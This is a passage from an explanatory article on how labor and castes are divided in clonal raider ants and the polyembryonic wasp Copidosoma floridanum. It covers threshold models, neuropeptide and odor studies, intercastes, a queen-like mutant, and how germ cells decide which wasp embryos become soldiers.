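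1. If the ant is idle, it takes up the task with the same probability as in the fixed-threshold model, with η at 2.
2. If the ant spent the step on the task, lower θ by a learning step ξ.
3. If it did not, raise θ by a forgetting step φ.
4. If θ has passed its upper or lower bound, set it back to that bound.

In their main simulation, the learning rate ξ was 10, the forgetting rate φ was 1, and every threshold started at 500 and could range from 1 to 1,000. At these rates, an ant had to spend only one eleventh of its time, about 9 percent, on a task to keep its threshold from rising. If it spent more, its threshold fell and it became increasingly sensitive to that task.

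The simulated colony had five identical ants and two tasks. Small random disturbances, which stood for differences in local conditions, were enough to make the ants specialize in different tasks. Three came to spend about 55 percent of their time on the first task. The other two spent about 80 percent of their time on the second, since there were fewer of them to meet the same demand. In larger simulated colonies, specialization depended on the balance between learning and forgetting. Every ant became a specialist in both tasks when forgetting was very slow, and none specialized when it was fast.

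A smaller example shows how one lucky find can separate two ants. Suppose ants A and B both start with a foraging threshold of 50. The learning and forgetting steps are both 10, thresholds stay between 10 and 90, and an ant always leaves when the larvae's need reaches its threshold. A trip that brings back food resets the need to zero. In the first round both ants go out, but only A finds prey. In this example, B's unsuccessful trip counts as not having done the task.

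| Round | Need when foraging starts | Ants that go out | A's threshold afterwards | B's threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | A and B | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | A | 30 | 70 |
| 3 | 30 | A | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | A | 10 | 90 |

Luck matters only in the first round. After that, A responds before the need is great enough for B to respond, and each trip widens the gap between them. B can still forage, but will do so only if the need reaches 90.

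Real ants are less predictable, so the first find should influence an ant's future without determining it. The probability formula gives the size of this effect if the need stays at 50 and every trip after the first round counts as doing the task. An ant with a threshold of 50 then has a 53 percent chance of reaching the lower bound before the upper one. One lucky find lowers the threshold to 40 and raises that chance to 78 percent. One failure raises the threshold to 60 and reduces the chance to 29 percent.

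Under the 1998 rule, an ant that searches in vain has still performed the task, so its threshold should fall. In the raider ant experiment, however, ants that searched in vain became less willing to go out. If thresholds explain this result, they must depend on how a trip turns out, not just on the ant having made it. Some earlier models had assumed that success raises the chance of another trip and failure lowers it.

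### Whether an ant can change back

One can test the reinforcement rule by removing a specialist and returning it later. If ant A disappears after the fourth round, the need climbs to 90 and B goes out. Each round, B's threshold falls by 10 while the absent A's rises by 10, so after four rounds both are back at 50. If A returns before then, it takes its job back, but if it returns later, B keeps the job. With fixed thresholds, A would always take over again.

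Theraulaz and colleagues simulated the same test with 100 ants and removed the 50 that specialized in one task. The remaining ants began to take over the task if the specialists were gone for more than about 1,700 time units. They tended to keep doing it after the specialists returned only if the absence lasted more than about 3,700 time units.

Ravary and his co-authors did not later give their trained ants the opposite experience, so their experiment cannot show whether the roles were reversible. Tanaka and colleagues tested role reversal in *Diacamma*, a queenless ant that is not clonal and in which younger workers nurse and older ones forage. They split colonies into forager-only and nurse-only groups, in which 105 of 391 foragers took up nursing and 37 of 490 nurses took up foraging. After seven days, the researchers put nurses back with the foragers.

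Switches from foraging to nursing lasted more often than switches from nursing to foraging. Even though the original nurses were available again in the reunited colonies, about 47 percent of the foragers that had become nurses were still nursing, and only about 1 percent had gone back to foraging. The researchers followed them for up to 19 days. Among the nurses that had become foragers, about 78 percent returned to nursing and only about 3 percent kept foraging.

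The foragers' behavior fits the reinforcement rule, but the nurses' does not. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the difference may be related to reproduction. Nurses in this species have active ovaries and can gain by returning to the nest, whereas foragers have mostly lost the ability to lay eggs. The evidence from the foragers is also weaker than it looks, because those that switched to nursing had been the least active foragers to begin with and may already have been close to changing roles. An earlier experiment with carpenter ants, which the researchers discuss, found that workers of both ages followed their most recent experience, but the observations covered only three days.

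Chance may also affect when an ant changes roles. In *Ant behavioral maturation is mediated by a stochastic transition* (2021), researchers tracked more than 500 ants for more than 100 days and found that most were in a stable nurse or forager state. The ants that changed did so quickly, and their chance of changing did not depend on their age. Foragers may therefore be older on average simply because older ants have had more time to switch.

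Evidence suggests that clonal raider ants keep their roles for weeks, but we don't know how easily experience can undo those roles. Findings from *Diacamma* may not apply to them, because *Diacamma* workers differ in age and fertility, and the raider ant experiment deliberately excluded those differences.

### Brain chemistry and brood care

A threshold describes an ant's behavior, so when it changes, something inside the ant must change too. In *Ancient feeding-related neuropeptides regulate alloparenting in ants*, Paul, Kay and colleagues (2026) looked for this change among neuropeptides, small molecules that nerve cells release to adjust the activity of other cells. They started from a difference in behavior between younger and older clonal raider ants. In colonies with both age groups, 12-day-old ants spent 42 percent of their time touching larvae and 16 percent foraging, while four-month-old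 ants spent 19 percent touching larvae and 58 percent foraging.

To test many substances, the researchers placed single ants in narrow corridors with one larva each and filmed them for five hours. Young ants touched the larva 75 percent of the time and old ants 40 percent, so the difference persisted outside the colony. The age groups did not differ in how long they touched a piece of food, which suggests they differed in their response to larvae in particular.

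The team soaked ants in solutions of 61 neuropeptides, one at a time, and retested the 12 most promising at several doses. Two had consistent effects. Neuropeptide F (NPF) increased the time ants spent with larvae, and allatostatin A (AstA) reduced it. In other insects, hunger raises NPF, which promotes feeding, and a full stomach raises AstA, which stops it. Older raider ants had less NPF and more AstA in parts of the brain than younger ones, which fits their weaker interest in larvae.

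The researchers then changed the amounts directly. Injecting NPF made young ants spend more time in contact with a larva during the first part of the encounter, and suppressing the gene for NPF made them spend less. AstA had the opposite effect in both tests. Raising and lowering each peptide changed behavior in opposite directions, and a second method of suppressing the genes gave similar results, which is good evidence that the peptides help cause the behavior. However, the injections had no clear effect once the ants began leaving the larva for short walks. The corridors had nowhere to forage, so the experiments do not directly show that AstA makes ants go out for food.

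Hunger changed the levels of the same two peptides. Young ants that had gone without food for eight days had more NPF and less AstA than fed ants, and they spent more time with the larvae but did not eat them. Paul and colleagues also cite earlier work in which well-fed raider ants foraged more than starved ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in insects.

This may also help explain the 2007 result, because if the successful ants ate while in the cup with prey, being better fed may have helped keep them foraging. Hunger alone probably doesn't account for the lasting roles, since both groups shared the colony's food for weeks before the final observations. Measuring NPF and AstA in ants with opposite foraging histories would show whether experience acts through these peptides. So far, the evidence links them to variation between ants of different ages or nutritional states, but not between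 well-fed sisters of the same age.

### A larval odor that acts on the whole colony

Clonal raider ant larvae also reduce egg-laying in adults through an odor that only they give off, methyl 3-ethyl-2-hydroxy-4-methylpentanoate (MEHMP). Piqueret, Weissflog and colleagues (2026) identified it in *Offspring chemical control of adult reproductive transitions in a social insect*. In colonies that the team sampled every day, the odor appeared when the eggs hatched, increased as the larvae grew, and faded shortly before they stopped feeding.

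The researchers kept groups of 12 workers in chambers with controlled airflow and gave every group pupae, in case pupae stimulate egg-laying. Workers with no exposure to larvae laid a median of 1.00 egg each, and workers in contact with larvae laid none. Workers that could only smell larvae in the next chamber laid 0.67, as did workers that received synthetic MEHMP and no larvae. MEHMP therefore seems to explain the whole effect of smelling larvae, but only a third of the effect of living among them. Touch or less volatile chemicals may account for the rest. The synthetic dose was high for 12 ants, since it contained as much of the main natural form of MEHMP as roughly 35 to 71 larvae produce in a day.

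This finding concerns the colony's shared cycle, not the division of labor within it. The odor spreads through the air, so it can reach foragers that rarely touch larvae as well as nurses that are always among them, and it suppresses egg-laying in both. According to the Max Planck Society's *Ant larvae control parental care by using odor signals* (2026), the workers continue to divide nursing and foraging while their reproduction stays synchronized. A shared signal like this can change what all the ants do without making them less alike. NPF and AstA, by contrast, vary from ant to ant and can make two ants respond differently to the same larva.

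### The risk that comes with foraging

A role that begins with a lucky find can have lasting effects on an ant's health. Foragers in the nematode experiment became infected sooner than nurses, but by the second colony cycle every ant the researchers sampled had worms, and the two groups carried similar numbers. In the fourth cycle, however, foragers carried an average of 86 worms each and nurses 47, probably because the foragers kept picking up more outside.

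The worms settle in a gland in the ant's head and harm the ant. When Li and colleagues infected ants deliberately, 75 percent survived for 51 days, compared with 97 percent of uninfected ants. The researchers did not compare the survival of foragers and nurses, so the 22-point difference measures the effect of infection, not of foraging. But since foragers carry more worms, infection probably reduces their survival more than it does nurses'.

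Infection also changes the ants' roles by keeping them in the nest. In colonies with both infected and uninfected ants, the uninfected ones stayed in the nest as much as the infected ones. Li and colleagues infer that nematodes weaken the division of labor and crowd more ants together in the nest. In a further test with heavier infections, crowding helped the worms spread. On average, they reached 93 percent of the previously uninfected ants in crowded colonies, compared with 57 percent where the ants had more room.

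## Body size, age and genotype: what small differences between ants do

To study chance and experience, researchers matched their ants for age and body size, but an undisturbed colony of clonal raider ants contains several batches of workers of different ages and a few larger ants called intercastes. These differences don't require any genetic variation, and they could mean that a clone already contains ants suited to different jobs.

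### Regular workers and intercastes

A regular worker usually has two ovarioles and no eyes. An intercaste has four to six ovarioles and usually a pair of vestigial eyes, visible as small dark spots on the head. The middle section of its body is also more clearly segmented, as in ants that grow wings, and the largest intercastes occasionally have wing buds. Ulrich and colleagues put the usual share of intercastes at 3.7 to 6.3 percent of a colony, but colonies in which half or more of the ants are intercastes also exist and function.

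Intercastes also forage less than regular workers. This fits a pattern in many social insects, where the individuals best equipped to reproduce are the least likely to forage.

Large size, extra ovarioles and eyes tend to appear together, so it is hard to tell how food or temperature produces these traits in a growing larva. Rearing conditions might act on the ovaries and eyes directly, or they might change only the larva's overall growth, which then leads to the queen-like traits.

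### Does the environment act only through size?

Piekarski, Valdés-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) aimed to distinguish these possibilities in *Static allometries of caste-associated traits vary with genotype but not environment*. Static allometry is the relationship between a trait and body size among individuals at the same stage of life. For a trait that an ant either has or lacks, it is a curve showing the probability of having the trait at each size. In raider ants, the curve for extra ovarioles is S-shaped. Small ants almost never develop them, and large ants almost always do.

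The team set up 40 colonies, each with 25 adult caregivers, and gave each colony 25 young larvae from a single colony of clonal line B. Ten colonies had line B caregivers and stayed at 28 °C with plenty of food. The other thirty had line A caregivers. Ten of these had the same temperature and food as the line B colonies, ten stayed at 23 °C, and ten stayed at 28 °C but received half as much prey half as often.

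Larvae were less likely to develop extra ovarioles and eyes if they had less food, a cooler nest or line B caregivers. But these conditions also made the larvae grow into smaller adults, and once the researchers accounted for body size, rearing conditions had no detectable further effect (*p* = 0.635). Researchers could correctly classify 93 percent of the ants by size alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the ants with a body size of 100 units develop extra ovarioles, and that the odds double with each additional unit. At size 103 the odds are 8 to 1, a chance of 89 percent, and at size 97 they are 1 to 8, a chance of 11 percent. If poor feeding makes a larva stop growing at 97 instead of 100, its chance of extra ovarioles drops from 50 percent to 11 percent. If it reaches 100 despite poor feeding, its chance is still 50 percent, the same as for a well-fed ant of that size.

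Genotype, by contrast, changed the size at which ants developed extra ovarioles. The researchers measured 100 ants from each of three closely related lines, A, B and M, choosing the larger ants in each colony to include enough intercastes. Line M ants developed extra ovarioles at the smallest sizes, followed by line B and then line A. The share of ants with extra ovarioles rose about equally steeply with size in all three lines. In the invented example, a second line might reach 50 percent at size 97, so 89 percent of its ants would have extra ovarioles at size 100. Line M ants also grow to a smaller average size, whichever line rears them. Their genes therefore make the ants smaller but also lower the size at which queen-like traits appear, and these two effects push the number of intercastes in opposite directions.

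In Rockefeller University's *How ant queens are made*, Piekarski concludes that, as far as the team can tell, no environmental factor changes the relationship between size and caste. The data support a slightly narrower claim, because the team tested only three factors, each at two levels, on larvae of one line. Most of the comparisons had at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference between the lines, but the team could have missed a smaller one.

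The experiment also does not show that size is the cause. A hormone could both make a larva grow and switch on the development of eyes and ovaries, in which case size would predict these traits without causing them. Piekarski and colleagues point to an experiment in another species, the pharaoh ant, in which a substance that mimics juvenile hormone made worker larvae grow larger and develop queen-like traits, though not ovaries, which workers of that species lack.

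### How caregivers change the larvae

Caregivers' genes can affect the body of a hatched larva only through the care it receives. Piekarski, Valdés-Rodríguez and Kronauer (2023), in *Conditional indirect genetic effects of caregivers on brood*, tested how robust this influence is. They gave line B larvae to line A or line B caregivers that were about a week or a month old, in colonies of 25 or 50. Line A caregivers reared a larger share of intercastes than line B caregivers did in all three combinations of age and colony size tested.

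Other effects of the caregivers were much less stable. With 50 caregivers, more larvae survived under line B, but with 25, more survived under line A. Each colony had 50 larvae, so the smaller colonies also had fewer adults per larva, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of colony size from the effect of that ratio.

No one knows how line A caregivers produce more intercastes. In a companion experiment, colonies with line B caregivers ate less than the others, so their larvae may have had less food. But the researchers could measure only what the whole colony ate, and the experiment produced too few intercastes to show a reliable difference between the lines.

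A natural raider ant colony contains a single clonal line, so differences between lines cannot explain why one larva becomes an intercaste and its sister doesn't. Uneven feeding is an obvious possible cause, since less food makes smaller ants with fewer queen-like traits, but testing this would require measuring how much each larva eats.

### The queen-like mutant

Environmental changes did not separate size from queen-like traits, but a mutation apparently did. According to the Harvard Gazette (2023), the first mutants turned up in Kronauer's laboratory in 2015. They had wings, or scars where wings had fallen off. Nobody had ever reported a queen or a winged female in this species.

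In *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites*, Trible, Chandra and colleagues (2023) first tested whether the wings came from unusual rearing. They had winged ants and normal workers rear each other's eggs. Every egg produced the same type of ant as the one that laid it, so the cause was inherited.

The mutants were on average 4.2 percent longer than normal workers. In two related species that still have queens, the queens are about 16 and 22 percent longer than the workers. To compare ants of equal size, the researchers left out the eight largest mutants and the seven smallest normal ants. The two groups then no longer differed reliably in average length, but the mutants still had more ovarioles, larger eyes and a longer middle section. This shows that genes can change what body an ant develops at a given size, as do the differences between lines A,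 B and M, though the mutation had a far larger effect.

The likely cause is a change to one stretch of chromosome 13. Normal workers of this line carry two different versions of it, while the mutants carry two copies of the same version. The stretch contains 186 genes, including 24 of the species' 27 *CYP9* genes, which may help control the hormones of metamorphosis. But the mutants also differ from normal ants by 28 small mutations elsewhere. Geneticists would usually cross the two types to find out which change is responsible, but these ants reproduce asexually, so they cannot be crossed.

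The mutants laid about twice as many eggs as normal workers, 0.43 per ant per day compared with 0.19. They also had more trouble emerging from the pupa, perhaps because of their bulky wings. All of them survived when they made up no more than a tenth of the pupae in a colony, but only about 50 percent did when they made up more than half. The researchers see a resemblance between the mutants and parasitic ants that have no workers of their own and live off the workers of another species.

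The team also filmed colonies of 16 ants on foraging raids, in which a scout finds prey and then recruits nestmates. All-mutant colonies raided about as often as normal colonies, but their raids averaged 3.9 ants instead of 8.8. In mixed colonies, with eight ants of each type, normal scouts started an average of 6.75 raids and mutant scouts only 1.5. Mutants could evidently scout when no normal workers were present, but they did little scouting in mixed colonies. The experiment used only four pure colonies of each type and eight mixed ones, but the fixed-threshold model predicts this pattern when two types differ in how readily they respond.

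### Why thresholds alone predict only divergence

In 2021, Ulrich and colleagues tested that expectation more broadly by comparing pure colonies with mixed ones. In the model, ants in a pure colony spend an average fraction δ/α of their time on a task, where δ is the demand rate and α is the ants' efficiency. This fraction doesn't depend on their thresholds, so the two types work equally in pure colonies. In a mixed colony, the more sensitive type does more of the work, so mixing can only increase the difference between the types. They also expected mixed colonies to divide labor more than pure ones, because a wider range of thresholds should make ants differ more and keep their ranking more stable.

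### What happened in 120 colonies

The researchers ran four experiments, each comparing two kinds of pure colony with a half-and-half mix. Two experiments mixed clonal lines A and B, one using A larvae and the other B larvae. The third mixed ants about one month old with ants about three months old, and the fourth mixed regular workers with intercastes. In each experiment, the researchers matched the ants for other traits as closely as they could and gave every colony one larva per worker. They again measured how widely each ant roamed.

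| Difference between the ants | Ants per colony | Pure colonies | Mixed colonies | Effect of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype | 16 | Line B roamed more than line A | Line B still roamed more, but by less | The types became more alike |
| Age | 16 | Old ants roamed more than young ants | Old ants roamed more | No detectable change in the gap |
| Body size | 8 | No reliable difference | Regular workers roamed more than intercastes | The types moved apart |

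Only differences in body size gave the result expected from thresholds alone. Intercastes on their own roamed roughly as much as regular workers on their own, so their tendency to stay at the nest depended on having regular workers around. An intercaste's body does not commit it to one job the way a soldier's can.

The age difference, by contrast, was already present in pure colonies. This agrees with the single-ant tests by Paul and colleagues, in which older batches of ants spent gradually less time with a larva. Age seems to change the ants themselves, and in the 2021 experiment the researchers detected no change in the gap when young and old ants shared a nest.

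The genotype result contradicts the model most directly. Lines A and B behaved differently in pure colonies, where thresholds alone predict no difference, and became more alike in mixed colonies, where the model predicts they will become less alike.

### Adding efficiency to the model

Ulrich and colleagues could reproduce all three outcomes by letting the types differ in efficiency as well as threshold. Suppose a colony of 100 ants needs 60 units of work per time step. All the ants have the same threshold, but an ordinary ant does 2 units per step and an efficient ant does 4.

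In a colony of 100 ordinary ants, 30 must be working at any time, while in a colony of 100 efficient ants, only 15 must. In a mixed colony with 50 of each, both types face the same need and have the same threshold, so they work equally often. Ten of each are enough, because 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 60. Both types therefore spend 20 percent of their time on the task, up from 15 percent for the efficient ants and down from 30 percent for the ordinary ones. The efficient ants work more than they would in an all-efficient colony because their less efficient nestmates leave the need higher.

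Differences in threshold have the opposite effect if the efficient ants are also slower to respond. In the next table, the ordinary ants' threshold stays at 10 while the efficient ants' threshold varies. The simplified calculation is the same as before, for a large colony with one task, η = 2 and τ = 0.2.

| Efficient ants' threshold | Ordinary ants' time at work, pure → mixed | Efficient ants' time at work, pure → mixed | Gap, in percentage points |
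|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% → 20% | 15% → 20% | 15 → 0 |
| 16 | 30% → 30% | 15% → 15% | 15 → 15 |
| 30 | 30% → 43% | 15% → 9% | 15 → 34 |

Ants with the same difference in efficiency can therefore converge, diverge or show no change, depending on how their thresholds differ. In simulations by Ulrich and colleagues, the genotype result matched cases where efficiency mattered more, and the body-size result matched cases where threshold mattered more. The age result fell in between, where the two effects canceled out.

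When the colonies had line A larvae, mixing changed the behavior of line A workers more than that of line B workers. With line B larvae there was no such imbalance. Demand from the larvae may explain the difference, because the model produces an imbalance when demand is too high for the less efficient type to meet alone. The less efficient ants then have little time to spare even in a pure colony, so mixing mainly makes the efficient ants work more.

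### When more variety means more division of labor

In the first row of the table, the mixed colony has two types of ant but no division of labor between them, because both spend a fifth of their time on the task. In the second row, one type works 30 percent of the time and the other 15 percent, just as they do in pure colonies. Mixing types can therefore increase division of labor even if neither reacts to the other.

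The living colonies showed a similar pattern. Colonies of mixed age or body size generally divided labor more than uniform ones. Colonies of mixed genotype divided labor more than colonies of only line B, but not detectably more than colonies of only line A. Variety increases division of labor if it makes members differ in how readily they take up a task. It may have no effect if members differ mainly in how much they get done once they start, because the more efficient workers then make up for the less efficient ones.

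The efficiency explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The researchers did not measure how efficient their ants were. They added efficiency after the simpler model had failed, and a model with more adjustable quantities can fit more outcomes. The 2023 caregiver study does not provide independent support. Its line B ants covered more ground in the foraging area than line A ants while their colonies ate less, but the experimenters had put the food directly into the nest chamber, so the extra travel does not show that line B ants are poor foragers.

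Ants could also become more alike by copying or otherwise influencing one another. The expanded model shows that they can converge without such influence, but doesn't rule it out. A direct test would measure how much food each type brings home per hour outside the nest and use those figures to predict what happens in a mixed colony.

The half-and-half design also doesn't show what happens at natural proportions, where intercastes are usually about one ant in twenty. When Ulrich and colleagues simulated other ratios, replacing one type with the other sometimes changed the amount of work in proportion to the number replaced, and sometimes by more or less. They have not yet tested these predictions in living colonies.

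## Polyembryonic wasps: soldiers are the embryos without germ cells

Larvae of the wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* get their permanent roles as embryos, unlike intercaste raider ants, which forage less than their nestmates but can still forage. Embryos with germ cells, the cells that give rise to eggs or sperm, become reproductive larvae and eventually adult wasps, while those without become soldiers.

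### From one egg to thousands of larvae

A female wasp lays one or two eggs inside the egg of a plusiine moth, such as the cabbage looper. As in ants and bees, fertilized eggs become females and unfertilized eggs become males. The moth's egg hatches as usual, and the caterpillar feeds and grows while the wasps develop inside it. In the American wasps that Lindsay (2009) describes in *Factors Affecting Caste Development, Brood Type, and Sex Ratios*, the host takes about 14 days to reach its fifth and last instar (a stage between molts).

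The ball of cells that forms from the wasp's egg has a continuous outer layer. According to *Gene Expression of Protein-Coding and Non-Coding RNAs Related to Polyembryogenesis*, this layer folds inward and begins to divide the ball into separate embryos. Gordon (2006), in *Polyembryonic Proliferation*, found that all the embryonic cells were copying their DNA, but that cell division varied by place and time. The mass therefore doesn't grow by simultaneous doublings.

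Soldiers appear long before the other larvae. Lindsay writes that in a female clone, one or two soldiers develop during the caterpillar's first instar and more follow until the fourth. Bowker et al. (2014) put the first soldiers even earlier, before the moth's egg has hatched. The remaining embryos develop into larvae only in the caterpillar's last instar. These larvae are rounder than the slender soldiers, have smaller mandibles, and pupate in the caterpillar's remains. The soldiers never molt or pupate, and they dry out and die once their siblings have eaten the host around them.

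### How many larvae, and how many soldiers

Published brood sizes differ widely. Corley and Strand, in *Regulation of Caste Fate in the Polyembryonic Wasp Copidosoma floridanum*, give about 1,000 reproductives and 50 soldiers per egg, so soldiers are just under 5 percent of the brood. Lindsay gives up to 2,000 reproductives and an average of 30 soldiers, which puts the soldiers' share as low as 1.5 percent. Bowker et al. report 20 to 200 soldiers. Giron et al. (2007) report up to 3,000 embryos and a soldier share of up to 24 percent.

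These figures conflict less than they seem. The highest are maximums and may come from different broods. Multiplying 3,000 embryos by 24 percent gives 720 soldiers, more than three times the top of Bowker's range. A share near 24 percent is more likely in a small brood, or in one that shares its host with a competitor, because clones make more soldiers when they face competition. The count also depends on the clone's sex and on when researchers open the caterpillar, since soldiers accumulate from one instar to the next.

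Soldiers' share of the brood also depends on host size. *Environmental and genetic controls of soldier caste in a parasitic social wasp* (Watanabe, Nishide and colleagues, 2012) found no relationship between the number of soldiers and the caterpillar's maximum weight, although heavier caterpillars produce many more adult wasps. Fifty soldiers are about 5 percent of the brood in a caterpillar that feeds 1,000 reproductives, but 2.4 percent in one that feeds 2,000. A few percent is a reasonable figure for a female clone in an American host with no competitor.

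### One cell in four

Two teams published the germ-cell explanation in 2004. *Early blastomere determines embryo proliferation and caste fate in a polyembryonic wasp* traces the difference between the castes back to the mother, who supplies the egg with germ plasm, the material that makes a cell part of the germ line. When the egg has divided into four cells, only one of them inherits the germ plasm, and that cell founds the germ line. As the embryo mass breaks up, some of the new embryos contain descendants of that cell and others don't.

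The second team, Donnell, Corley and colleagues, tracked the germ line with Vasa, a protein that marks it, in *Caste determination in a polyembryonic wasp involves inheritance of germ cells* (2004). The *vasa* gene helps specify germ cells in fruit flies, where it was first identified, and vertebrates and many invertebrates have related genes. In the four-cell wasp embryo, Vasa marks one cell. In embryos that receive this cell's descendants, the descendants move to the rear and form the gonads and germ cells of a reproductive larva, according to *Further Development 23.5*, a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press.

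Human germ cells also form early, but they then become dormant until sexual maturity. Biologists believe this dormancy protects them from genetic errors during cell division. Michael Strand, a member of Donnell's team, told UGA Research Magazine that the wasp's germ cells skip dormancy and proliferate. They would need to proliferate because the descendants of one cell must supply a thousand or more embryos.

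### Removing the germ-line cell

The Vasa pattern alone doesn't show that germ cells determine caste, because an embryo's position in the mass, for example, might affect both its supply of germ cells and its later form. To test whether germ cells do determine caste, Donnell and colleagues removed single cells from four-cell embryos. Most of the resulting broods consisted only of soldiers when the removed cell was the one marked by Vasa, but broods contained both castes when it was a different cell.

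Removing any cell injures the embryo and leaves it with three cells instead of four. If injury or a smaller start were enough to make soldiers, removing the other cells should have had the same effect. The laser experiments in the other 2004 paper support the same conclusion and link the germ-line cell to how much the embryo proliferates. The evidence for the mechanism is strong, although not every brood without the marked cell consisted only of soldiers. Some germ plasm may have remained after the operation, or another cell may occasionally be able to take over.

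The result also shows that soldiers are obligately sterile, meaning that no change in their circumstances could make them fertile, because they have no cells from which eggs or sperm could develop. A larva that fails to breed only because it dies young, or because food or hormones keep its ovaries from developing, might be fertile if it lived longer or its conditions changed. A raider ant that isn't laying eggs can start again within days of losing the larvae she was nursing.

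This difference affects how a clone can replace lost members. Some nurses in a raider ant colony can start to forage if the colony loses its foragers. But when a wasp clone loses its soldiers, the embryos that already contain germ cells probably would not replace them. The clone needs new embryos without germ cells, so it can replace soldiers only while its embryos are still multiplying.

Germ cells evidently affect much more than fertility, because a larva without them also develops earlier and has a different body. The gene fragments that Donnell and Strand isolated from the two castes included sequences similar to genes for cuticle, protein digestion and odor detection. Those differences presumably arise after an embryo has or hasn't received germ cells, but we can't tell from them how a few cells change the development of all the others.

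### What the caterpillar contributes

Before the germ-cell experiments, researchers tested whether the caterpillar's hormones determine which embryos become soldiers. *Caste formation in the polyembryonic wasp Copidosoma floridanum* describes treating hosts with methoprene, a synthetic substitute for juvenile hormone. The caterpillars went through an extra instar, but the proportion of soldiers didn't change.

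Removing the caterpillar's source of ecdysteroids, the hormones that make insects molt, did stop soldiers from developing. But embryos that were ready to develop became soldiers even when the researchers moved them into moth pupae, so they did not need a host at a particular stage. Ecdysteroids seem to let soldier embryos develop, but not to determine which embryos become soldiers.

Corley and Strand moved wasp embryos of every stage into unparasitized hosts of every stage to separate the influence of the embryo from that of its surroundings, and found that both affected caste. Even if caste depends only on germ cells, host conditions could affect it by changing how the embryo mass divides, and so how many embryos end up without germ cells.

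### More soldiers when a competitor arrives

Another parasitic wasp, *Microplitis demolitor*, lays its eggs in caterpillars that may already contain *Copidosoma*. Its larvae have large fighting mandibles, and usually only one species survives in a host. Lindsay cites laboratory work in which *Copidosoma* responded to such competitors by producing more soldiers and fewer reproductive larvae, and usually won.

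In *Copidosoma floridanum Rapidly Alters Production of Soldier Embryos in Response to Competition*, Smith, Shirley and Strand (2017) found that the clone produces extra soldiers by forming more embryos without germ cells. The rule that turns an embryo into a soldier stayed the same. If embryos with germ cells had become soldiers instead, that would have contradicted the 2004 explanation.

An invented example shows how sensitive that number can be. Suppose one embryo and all its descendants split in two ten times, giving 1,024 embryos. Whenever an embryo with germ cells splits, there is a 1 percent chance that all the germ cells end up in one half. The other half and all its descendants will become soldiers. On average, the brood will contain about 50 soldiers. If the chance is 2 percent, it will contain about 98.

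A later change must be larger to produce the same number of soldiers. If the chance stays at 1 percent for the first seven rounds, it must rise to about 4.3 percent for the last three to produce 98 soldiers. Real embryos do not split so evenly, but a late competitor should still be harder to respond to because fewer divisions remain. Watanabe and colleagues write that competitors are known to increase the number of female soldiers when they enter a caterpillar in its first or second instar.

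Extra soldiers could also come from extra divisions among embryos that have already lost their germ cells. In 2012, Watanabe and colleagues suggested that an environmental factor might temporarily stimulate the cells of soldier embryos to divide. They also suggested that conditions in the host might modify genes in the germ cells, turning would-be reproductives into soldiers. The 2017 result counts against the second idea but is compatible with the first, since the number of embryos without germ cells would increase if germ cells were shared less equally or if those embryos multiplied faster.

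The chorion, or shell, of the *M. demolitor* egg triggered the increase, which Smith and colleagues describe as a specific response to this kind of competition. A signal from the shell is useful because it can reach the clone before the competing larva hatches and starts to fight. The embryos might detect a substance on the shell or react to a change it causes in the caterpillar.

### Inherited differences between clones

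Genes can explain why one clone makes more soldiers than another, though not why members of the same clone take different roles. Watanabe and colleagues tested this in Japan by mating females from one clone with males from another. Pairs from the same two clones had genetically identical mothers and genetically identical fathers, so the offspring of different pairs were related like full siblings. They reared these families in identical conditions and counted the soldiers in caterpillars at the third and sixth instars (the Japanese hosts have six instars rather than five).

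Families differed clearly, but wasps from places 50 to 100 kilometers apart did not. Broad-sense heritability, the share of variation that comes from genetic differences of any kind, ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. It was higher for male clones than for female clones, and especially low for females in sixth-instar caterpillars. Families whose male clones made many soldiers tended to have female clones that did too (the correlation was 0.92 across six families at the third instar and 0.87 across eight at the sixth), which suggests that much the same genes act in both sexes.

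Watanabe and colleagues conclude that genes mostly set the number of male soldiers, while the number of female soldiers also responds to the environment, including competitors. The lower heritability in females shows that something besides genes affected their numbers, but not that competitors did, because all the families grew up in the same conditions. Experiments that add a competitor give better evidence of its effect.

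Genes also affect when soldiers appear. Lindsay studied three variants of the gene for glucose phosphate isomerase, an enzyme that helps break down sugar. In earlier work, clones with two copies of variant 54 had produced their first soldiers later than clones with two copies of either of the others, and had lost to them when they shared a host. Lindsay bred several independent lines for each variant, which made it less likely that some other inherited difference in a single line was responsible. Lindsay concluded that the gene has a major effect on both when soldiers appear and which clone wins.

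### Male soldiers

*Male soldiers are functional in the Japanese strain of a polyembryonic wasp* reports that male soldiers attack competitors, whereas researchers working with American wasps found that they don't. To test the Japanese strain, researchers placed single soldiers in a drop of liquid with a young larva of another parasitic species and watched them for six hours. Depending on the opponent, between 29 and 52 percent of male soldiers gripped it in their mandibles for more than a minute, compared with about two thirds to five sixths of female soldiers. The males that attacked also took longer to begin than the females did.

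The presence and behavior of male soldiers vary across the genus as well as between the American and Japanese wasps:

| Wasps | Male soldiers | Attacks on other species |
|---|---|---|
| *C. floridanum*, United States | A few, late in the caterpillar's development | None |
| *C. floridanum*, Japan | More than 100, starting in the caterpillar's first or second instar | Yes, but less often than by females |
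| *C. bakeri* | Present | Yes |
| *C. koehleri* | None | – |

The Japanese researchers suspect that male soldiers originally defended their clones and that those in America later lost the behavior. This is plausible because soldiers are widespread in the genus, but comparing two populations cannot establish which behavior came first. American male soldiers may also be a by-product of how embryos divide. If chance leaves a few male embryos without germ cells, they will become soldiers whether or not soldiers are useful.

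Toga, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum*, report that the Vasa protein differs between the American and Japanese wasps, including a difference of ten amino acids near one end that earlier work had found. Vasa marks the germ line, so its gene is a reasonable place to look for the cause of the wasps' different soldiers, but a difference in sequence doesn't show that the gene is responsible.

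### What the soldiers do for the clone

Biologists have proposed two functions for soldiers. One is to defend the host against other parasites, including unrelated *Copidosoma* clones. The other is to kill brothers, which leaves more of the caterpillar for their sisters.

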